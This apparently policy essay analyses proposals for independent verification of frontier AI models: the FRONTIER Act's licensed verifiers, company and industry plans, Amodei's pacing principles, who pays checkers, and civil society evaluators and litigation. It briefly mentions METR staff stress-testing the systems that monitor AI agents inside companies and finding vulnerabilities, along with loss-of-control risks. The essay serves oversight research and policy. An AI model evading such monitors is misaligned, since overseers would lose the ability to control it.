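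The case for IVOs is that legislators and officials understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and a testing method written into law may soon be out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep improving their methods. The essay acknowledges this rationale but argues that competition could also lead verifiers to weaken their methods, because their customers are the companies they examine.

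States have tried offering developers legal protection for taking part. A California bill, SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Connecticut's pilot offers less protection, since a certificate would help a company in court without shielding it completely.

#### The Great American AI Act draft

A proposal for IVOs reached Congress on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

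Under the draft, CAISI would license IVOs to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. If a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the IVO would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of any states that had opted in. The attorneys general could then ask a court to impose a penalty or order the company to stop.

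That arrangement protects companies from arbitrary officials, because a judge hears both sides before anything happens. But it takes time, and a court may need weeks to understand evidence about a model that hundreds of engineers are already using.

The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

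#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The six sponsors include three from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. OpenAI endorsed it in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

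The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would move licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only "very large" developers would have to retain an IVO. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and, over the past three years, has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

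An IVO has a harder job than that auditor, because it must judge whether the framework is good enough. The developer has to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its work covers models in internal use. After each assessment, the two sides follow a timetable:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so the developer cannot edit it first.
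2. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems.
3. The IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If officials think the company has redacted too much, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the passage against the original. This improves on Anthropic's arrangement with METR, in which Anthropic decides what falls within the permitted categories.

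The bill goes well beyond the June draft on emergencies. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and executives who wilfully ignored one could go to prison for up to ten years.

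The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as one may have done in June.

#### What the bill leaves loose

The IVO has much less power outside an emergency. The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a company that fails to retain an IVO, denies it access or does not respond to its report, but no direct penalty for a company that responds and then changes nothing. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to specify when a company must take corrective action, so the system's strength depends heavily on rules that nobody has written yet.

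The standard is also loose. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Fathom welcomes this as a single public standard that does not fix one testing method in law. But on a plain reading, a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion counts as $10 billion of risk, so a model with anticipated benefits of $20 billion would pass. The standard does not specify whose benefits count, although much of the gain may go to the developer while bystanders bear the risk.

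Two IVOs could easily disagree about similar models because one expected greater medical benefits from AI. The bill also would not set a common risk threshold for IVOs to check. Each developer would keep choosing its own thresholds, and each IVO would propose its own benchmarks when applying for a licence, subject to federal minimum requirements.

Another weakness is the definition of a frontier model. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but not lower it. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, and developers keep getting more capability from each operation, so the law could cover fewer and fewer of the models it was written for.

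Competitors would also be slow to learn of a breach. An IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but the company only has to publish the regular reports. A rival that was holding back its own model might wait about seven months to read of the breach, unless the Secretary published a final emergency order first.

The bill would also take time to work. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the licensing rules would be due in July. Even if an IVO got its licence the day the rules were due, developers would have until July 2028 to retain one.

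The sponsors argue in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the country needs one standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. The bill would therefore bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The June draft limited this bar to three years, but the bill sets no end date. It is unclear whether the word "new" would spare laws already in force, such as California's. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal law.

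### The companies' own plans

#### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic published its legislative proposal on 10 June, six days after the congressional draft. The proposal would require testing for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic no longer thought transparency laws were enough. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real problem. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models posed serious cybersecurity risks. Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and models his proposed regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

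Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas, the government could block the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to those four areas and wants protections against political favouritism, which are sensible when one official's decision could cost a company billions.

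#### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint, which appeared in the same few weeks, relies more on the developer. Each developer would hire its own auditor, and CAISI would set the audit method but not the safety level a model must reach. Policymakers would get ongoing information, including on progress towards recursive self-improvement and the use of highly capable models inside companies. The government could advise against a release but not block it.

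Fathom considers this the weakest of the three June plans. It prefers a standard that defines what counts as safe enough, not only how to measure it. Fathom promotes IVOs, so it is not neutral, but the criticism is sound. Even an auditor who applies an approved method perfectly cannot tell the public whether a score of 31 is acceptable unless someone has set a limit.

In a separate guide to outside evaluations, published on 29 May, OpenAI argued that testers should examine the whole system, because what a model can do depends on the tools, memory and computing budget around it. A common standard would have to specify these conditions, or two companies could report different scores for equally capable models.

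In September, OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government stop models, a power that OpenAI's own blueprint had left out. Like the blueprint, the bill lets developers choose their own checkers.

#### Hassabis's standards body

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and fines offenders or bars them from the business. Its members' fees cover most of its costs, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

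If a single membership body examined all AI developers, no company could choose a more lenient examiner, as it could with competing independent verification organizations (IVOs), and companies' results would be easier to compare. The body could also update its tests without waiting for Congress, which fits Hassabis's call for an approach that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay prompted the talks, which began before that month's public argument about slowing AI. The companies had not announced an agreement on who would run the body or what would happen to a model that failed.

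One weakness in the analogy with FINRA is that an AI company could leave a voluntary body and carry on as before. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a broker who loses membership usually cannot go on trading. Congress would have to make membership in the AI body compulsory to give it similar authority. Such a law might also help with the antitrust problems that arise when competitors set rules together.

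Musk suggested a simpler system that week, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would let rivals evaluate their models. Rivals have the skills to do this and are unlikely to be too lenient. But they have a reason to exaggerate each other's faults, and each company would be showing its best work to the people most eager to copy it.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. Bogen's list includes measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about a failed check, an obligation to fix the problem and a clear division of responsibilities. An industry body could supply the standards, but it would probably need legal backing to make companies fix problems.

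### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, outlines legislation to bring this about and goes considerably further than Anthropic had in June. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

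Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a frontier model when it starts training or internal use, not only at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed third parties would test models, with a power to block internal training as well as releases.
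- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to admit them, as Anthropic already does voluntarily.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing.** Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not made matching gains.

The main change since June is that regulators would act earlier, while a company is still training a model or using it only for its own research.

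#### The speed limit

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. During the wait, Anthropic's staff may use a model that advances the frontier for safety and security work, but not for research meant to make future models more capable.

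If a company trained such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of capability research for about 12 percent of the time before its successor arrived. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out for 50 to 75 percent of that time. These percentages don't measure how much research would slow, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

A speed limit is practical as a common rule because it does not require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is, and an embedded evaluator with access to internal records could check the dates. But someone has to judge when a model is "significantly more capable", and capability scores can be uncertain by several months' worth of progress. Someone also has to separate safety research from capability research, and the same improvement in training methods may serve both. A signed report from a chip could show that the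 model ran, but not which kind of research the staff ran it for.

#### The pacing thresholds

The pacing principle resembles Pachocki's common limits, since both allow more capable models only when safety has advanced. Amodei would put this into law, while Pachocki proposed an agreement among developers. A law could bind a company that refused to sign an agreement, but a U.S. law would have little power over a developer in China. Amodei's September plan therefore called for coordinating with China on safety while continuing export controls on chips.

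Anthropic presented several voluntary steps as a start. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. It is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The steps make the proposal more believable, but a rival could not treat them as promises.

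Amodei also wants federal law to be a floor, so that states could go further in most areas. This is hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act's restrictions on the states. He also wants companies that comply with the federal law to remain open to lawsuits for failing to take reasonable care.

#### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but disagrees with the reasoning that leads up to the proposals.

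Amodei believes careful work can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks this is little evidence about much more powerful ones.

Mowshowitz also criticizes the "race to the top", Amodei's theory that Anthropic makes rivals safer by setting an example. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. If even the best company's precautions are "woefully inadequate", copying them adds too little safety to justify the extra speed. Amodei admits that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though with less influence, and Mowshowitz takes this as another reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to be ahead.

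These objections don't refute the five principles, but they affect what verification could achieve. If Amodei is right, confirming that a company is working carefully gives the public good reason to feel reassured, but if Mowshowitz is right, even an honest and thorough checker could approve something far too dangerous. The pacing principle partly addresses this worry because it would stop development when safety fell behind. Its value depends on regulators basing the thresholds on what safety requires, not on what the leading company already does.

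### The designs side by side

The June congressional draft has no row of its own because the FRONTIER Act replaced it. Hassabis's row is based on the assumption that the body would follow FINRA closely.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets a general test, the Commerce Department writes minimum rules, and IVOs propose methods | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | The IVO and federal officials, with a redacted report for the public | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
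| Anthropic, June | CAISI | Government tests models itself or authorises private testers | Partly a pooled fund | The tester and the government | The government, for four kinds of risk |
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI, for the audit method only | The developer | The developer | The auditor, with regular information for policymakers | The developer, after government advice |
| Hassabis's standards body | The industry body | The body uses its own examiners | Member companies, through fees | The body and the agency supervising it | The body, if the law makes membership compulsory |
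| Amodei, November | Legislation, including capability thresholds | Government tests models itself or licenses testers | Still open for embedded evaluators, whose funding Anthropic plans to cover in a separate proposal | Testers and embedded evaluators | The testing regime, including during training |

None of these designs gives competing developers the right to see the evidence. Those developers would have to rely on public summaries and trust the checker, which makes the checker's independence especially important.

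### Who should pay the checker?

The Institute for Law and AI's essay in AI Frontiers makes its main objection to IVOs here. Developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives the IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The developer chooses its checker and pays the fee.
2. Checkers compete for developers' business.
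3. A developer would rather hire a checker that is likely to approve its models.
4. Outsiders cannot easily tell a strict check from a lenient one until something goes wrong.
5. Lenient checkers therefore win business, strict ones lose it or relax, and standards fall.

The first premise is true of the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's blueprint, but not of every current arrangement, since Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI. Refusing payment does not entirely remove the problem, however, because the company still decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

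Competition is weaker today than the argument assumes, because so few organisations can test frontier models that a good one has little trouble finding work. Competition would increase if a law created a large market for testing. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditors to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

A developer with a strong record might choose a strict evaluator to impress customers, if customers could tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, explains why they often cannot. An evaluator can agree to a narrow scope and report honestly on it, and customers may mistake the report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the example is realistic.

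The standard warning about auditors paid by the companies they examine comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that research on financial audits finds a systematic bias towards conclusions that managers like. This evidence suggests that payment by the client biases auditors, but it does not show that paid audits are worthless. Part of the Enron problem also came from consulting work, which a rule could forbid.

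The checker's temptation can be written as a comparison. Leniency pays when

$$pV>qL$$

where $V$ is the future profit from a client, $p$ is the chance that a critical report loses that client, $L$ is what the checker would lose if others discovered its leniency, and $q$ is the chance that they do. With invented figures, a client worth $25 million and a 40 percent chance of losing it make honesty cost $10 million on average. If exposure would cost the checker $100 million but has only a 2 percent chance of happening, leniency costs $2 million. A purely selfish checker would be lenient. Each of the remedies below tries to change one of these quantities.

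Even an independent checker could misjudge whether a developer meets a safety threshold. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still notoriously difficult to design tests that measure what assessors want them to.

#### Licensing

Licensing gives an independent verification organisation (IVO) a reason to be rigorous, because it could lose a valuable licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified failed to reach the required level of safety, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. Officials could also order another assessment to test an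 IVO's findings, which would make lenient verification more likely to be exposed.

Because catastrophes are rare, a lenient independent verification organisation (IVO) might keep its licence for years before one occurred, and revoking the licence then would be too late to prevent the harm. An overcautious IVO might protect itself by listing every conceivable flaw, leaving officials to work out which ones mattered. If there were only two or three IVOs, the government might also hesitate to close one.

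Licensing also needs capable officials. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of an applicant's testing plan was adequate, yet supporters of IVOs assume that the government lacks this kind of knowledge. The bill allows panels of outside experts, which should help. But it also gives IVOs almost complete immunity from lawsuits over the catastrophes they fail to prevent. People could sue only for death or serious injury that an IVO caused through wilful misconduct. This immunity may persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but it also reduces what a careless IVO stands to lose.

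Fathom, one of the main promoters of the competitive market model, concedes that such a market fits voluntary checks more naturally than mandatory ones. This is significant because Fathom also thinks that checks for catastrophic risk should be mandatory.

#### Assigning the checker

A public body could instead assign a licensed checker to each developer. The developer might still pay, but it could not reward leniency with another contract, so $p$ would fall almost to zero. Rotating checkers regularly would help keep the two sides from growing too close. Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotation for checkers that work with a single company, and note that the United Kingdom already requires something similar for the auditors of listed companies.

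An evaluator may need months to understand a company's training systems, and rotation would force it to leave just as its questions were improving. There may also be too few qualified organisations to rotate. A small number of specialists could end up circulating among the same companies, knowing that a company they are evaluating might later hire them.

Whoever assigns examiners to companies also has great power. An administration could send the harshest examiners to a company it disliked, the kind of favouritism that worried Amodei in June. Choosing examiners at random from a qualified list would reduce this danger, although politics could still influence who got onto the list.

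#### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay for assessments but have no say in who carries them out. The companies would contribute to a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a contribution of 0.05 percent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. They compare these amounts with the fees large American companies pay their financial auditors.

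An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, such as experience trying to provoke bad behaviour from models and good internal security. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding. Anthropic's June framework also included pooled funding.

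A fund stops one company from buying a favourable report, but companies still share an interest in cheaper tests and fewer delays. If contributions were voluntary, they could withdraw together after a year of unfavourable reports, and a company that never joined would save money while benefiting from the industry's better reputation. Having the Forum start the fund adds to this concern, since its members are the companies that assessors would examine.

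A compulsory levy would resolve most of the objection, because companies could not threaten to stop paying, but it would require legislation. Governments already fund some regulators through fees on the industries they supervise, and the FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could fund the checks the same way.

#### Liability insurance

AI Frontiers presents mandatory liability insurance as the remedy. A developer would have to buy cover for the harm its models might cause, and the insurer would examine the developer before setting a price. Developers would still choose and pay their assessors, but an insurer that misjudged the risk or was too lenient would lose its own capital on claims. In the comparison above, $L$ would include the damage itself, making leniency expensive.

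Insurance could also influence companies between inspections. An insurer could charge less for better safeguards, and if the law required insurance, it could keep a model off the market by refusing to cover it. Officials would not have to decide exactly which safeguards were worth having.

Insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. Car insurers have millions of accidents to learn from, while AI insurers have no record of the catastrophes that matter most here. Koivula and Tlaie, who also want insurers to reward good assessments, warn that AI risks could be global and affect everyone at once. That would be a problem for insurers, who normally rely on most of their customers not claiming in the same year.

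Insurers also limit how much they will pay. With a policy limit of $1 billion, an insurer would bear 1 percent of a $100 billion disaster. Losses above the limit would cost it nothing, so it would have little reason to distinguish the risk of a $100 billion disaster from the risk of a far worse one. Courts would also have to hold developers liable, since an insurer pays only what its customer owes. Amodei and Mowshowitz both support liability but doubt that it can ensure safety on its own.

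For catastrophic risks, using a compulsory levy to pay for assigned, licensed checkers would answer the conflict-of-interest argument more directly than insurance could. Insurance would be more useful for the ordinary damage AI systems cause, because insurers would soon learn from claims if they had been too lenient.

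## What civil society does and is asked to do

Civil society here means nonprofits, academics, unions, consumer and rights groups, and the press. These groups examine AI developers, and several of the evaluators working inside AI companies are nonprofits. Civil society groups also help write the standards for these examinations, monitor the examiners, speak for the people AI affects, and sue. These roles can conflict. Because a company is unlikely to invite a group that is suing it, an evaluator that needs an invitation has a reason not to sue.

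### Carrying out the checks

Nonprofit evaluators test companies' safeguards as well as commenting on their reports. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside the company. A Redwood Research employee joined the OpenAI exercise. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. METR's president, Chris Painter, also gave the US Senate written testimony about the attack on Hugging Face.

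METR's most prominent finding was its November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached that figure. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half people working full-time. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

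METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic might have understated its earlier scores, which would make the later growth look steeper, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

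The headline figure is therefore a judgement based on several uncertain measurements. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's team had some disagreements. The acceleration might also apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, not to "messy" ones. METR was more confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. It also found no shortage of data or computing power holding Anthropic back.

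Anthropic did not comment at first. Later that month the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked it for the unredacted report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to provide the redacted material because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

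### Money and access

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, for work that includes tracking recursive self-improvement and investigating incidents. That is a lot for a nonprofit evaluator but little compared with what the companies it examines spend. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top category would have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, about 140 times as much.

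METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. Donations keep an evaluator from depending on its clients' fees, but donors may have interests of their own. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, discusses Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large foundation. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of these companies is coming to depend on their value.

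Evaluators whose grants come from donors with AI shares have a weak financial reason to avoid damaging reports. Such a report could lower the share price and leave less money for future grants, but any one evaluator would bear only a tiny part of the loss, and a donor who cares about AI safety may want such reports. A general collapse in AI shares would be more serious because it could cut many evaluators' budgets in the same year.

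Evaluators can also depend on developers for access. A commenter from Redwood, responding to *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, thought that losing Redwood's official relationships with developers would be a disappointment but "by no means an existential threat", because much of its work does not need them. METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, would have been impossible without the company's data. An organisation in METR's position therefore has reason to stay on good terms with a company even if it can do without the company's money.

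The press has funding ties too. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend that sum on journalism about AI. The money may pay for investigations that newspapers could not otherwise afford, but readers of an article about evaluators would want to know if the same movement had funded both the article and the evaluators.

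### The dispute over effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and some of them work for evaluators or AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to the movement and to the companies they would police. Some White House officials and AI executives are also concerned about the ties to companies.

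The critics have specific cases in mind. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. Companies and AI safety officials also say that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judging its models.

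The two complaints imply opposite errors. Someone who thinks effective altruists exaggerate the dangers of AI would expect their reviews to be too harsh, while someone worried about friendships would expect them to be too lenient. METR's November review is some evidence against both, since it agreed with Anthropic on the overall risk and disagreed with it on the warning threshold. But a handful of reports cannot rule out a slight bias in either direction, especially when readers cannot see most of the evidence.

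METR answers the criticisms about money and timing better than the one about personal relationships. An evaluator could require staff with close ties to a company to step aside from work on it, as Gyges would expect of accountants, but that work would then lose some of the few people who understand the systems well.

Replacing these evaluators would bring different problems. Consultancies such as Booz Allen already test AI, but they depend on clients for income. Eric Syphard, the firm's head of AI, told Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance and omit, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. A former adviser to President Trump proposed the programmer John Carmack. Carmack would be independent of the movement, but one person could not examine several companies at once.

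### Whom an assessment protects

Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Much of what lawmakers can learn comes from rights groups. Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva set out the main warnings in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* in September 2026.

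Their essay covers nearly every kind of proposed design, including audits of a single use, licensed verifiers, a central testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators embedded in companies. They write that outside assessment, which may sound like common sense, could fail if the system is badly built. It could overlook the most important mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

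The verification designs for frontier AI show how each failure might happen. A test of the finished model would miss the dangers of using it inside the company before release. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would examine only catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass while its model treated job applicants unfairly or encouraged a teenager to self-harm. Under Connecticut's pilot, a certificate can help a company defend itself in court, so a certificate based on a weak test would leave an injured person worse off than no test at all.

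Supporters of a narrow system can answer that its scope is deliberate. Few people can judge whether a model might help to build a biological weapon, and examining hiring tools as well would leave them less time for that work. Ordinary courts and regulators know far more about discrimination than about pathogens. This is a good answer as long as nobody treats a pass on catastrophic risk as approval of everything else, but it doesn't help people whose harms no regulator covers yet.

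The essay's main example is a 2021 New York City law on automated hiring tools. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked within the past year whether it selects people at different rates by sex and race, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. Bogen and her co-authors write that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The city's rules apply only when the tool largely replaces human judgement. The law also does not require an employer to act on a bad result, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

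Of the tools Bogen listed to Rubio-Licht, New York's law includes a measurement and a public summary, but no duty to fix anything. The White House Accord expects companies to fix problems but has no common measurement or public report.

Civil society groups can draft standards without entering a company. In an earlier report, *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) warned that people use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" so interchangeably that the words risk losing their meaning. The Accord's loose wording about who may do the checking shows this danger. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) made seven recommendations to policymakers about AI assurance, which they treat as an emerging field.

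Other proposals concern who gets to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by testers they select, though this overlooks government testing. Its clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and help fund them, combining licensing with something like the pooled fund. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* compares AI testing with software security, where people who find a flaw often have a place to report it, legal protection and sometimes a reward. People who test general-purpose AI do not yet have the same support. Better protection would help academics who want to test a model without an invitation, though they would still see only what the company has released.

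Consumer groups and unions hear every day from people affected when an employer uses AI to monitor staff or a company sells a chatbot to children. That makes them better placed to notice gaps in an audit than a biologist, who can help design a test about pathogens but has no special knowledge of these uses.

### Going to court

Groups that have neither access nor a seat can still sue. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are the consumer rights group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, 2026, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*). They want a judge to stop all the defendants from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze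 new models*).

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The nonprofits allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful in their complaint, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. They also quote warnings from the companies' executives. Swenson gives examples of such warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly".

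A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that such a loss can be enough, in a case a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna.

The rest of the case looks harder. An executive's warning is evidence that the company knew of a danger, but does not show that it broke a law. A judge may also be reluctant to halt an entire industry when Congress could act instead. Swenson thinks Congress is more likely to act now that Democrats have won control of it. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

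A case could produce evidence even if it ends without a freeze. If it survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the nonprofits could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Unlike METR, they would not need the companies' consent, although the judge would probably keep trade secrets out of public view. If the nonprofits won, the court would face the same problem as every other design. Its order would have to define recursive self-improvement, which would be hard when Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, and someone would have to check that the companies were obeying the order.

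### Who takes part and what the public may read

Many of these groups want more than the chance to react. Some argue that people will trust a verification system only if civil society has seats in it and the findings are public. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that public transparency is "really important" and that voluntary measures depend on companies' goodwill. Cotra also calls for public evidence. Stanford HAI says outside evaluators bring more varied perspectives and expertise than a company has.

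The opposing position is that some evidence, such as tests about weapons or details of how AI speeds up research, is too sensitive to share beyond a small circle of experts. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes its members' approach as "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" assessment, to be used "where appropriate". The concern is partly commercial and partly about safety. If METR had published everything it saw at Anthropic, other developers might have moved faster, undermining the pacing the report was meant to support. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed to the redactions.

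Those who want to limit access to a small group can also argue that few people would understand the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. But that uncertainty is also an argument for wider access, because a second opinion is most useful when experts are unsure.

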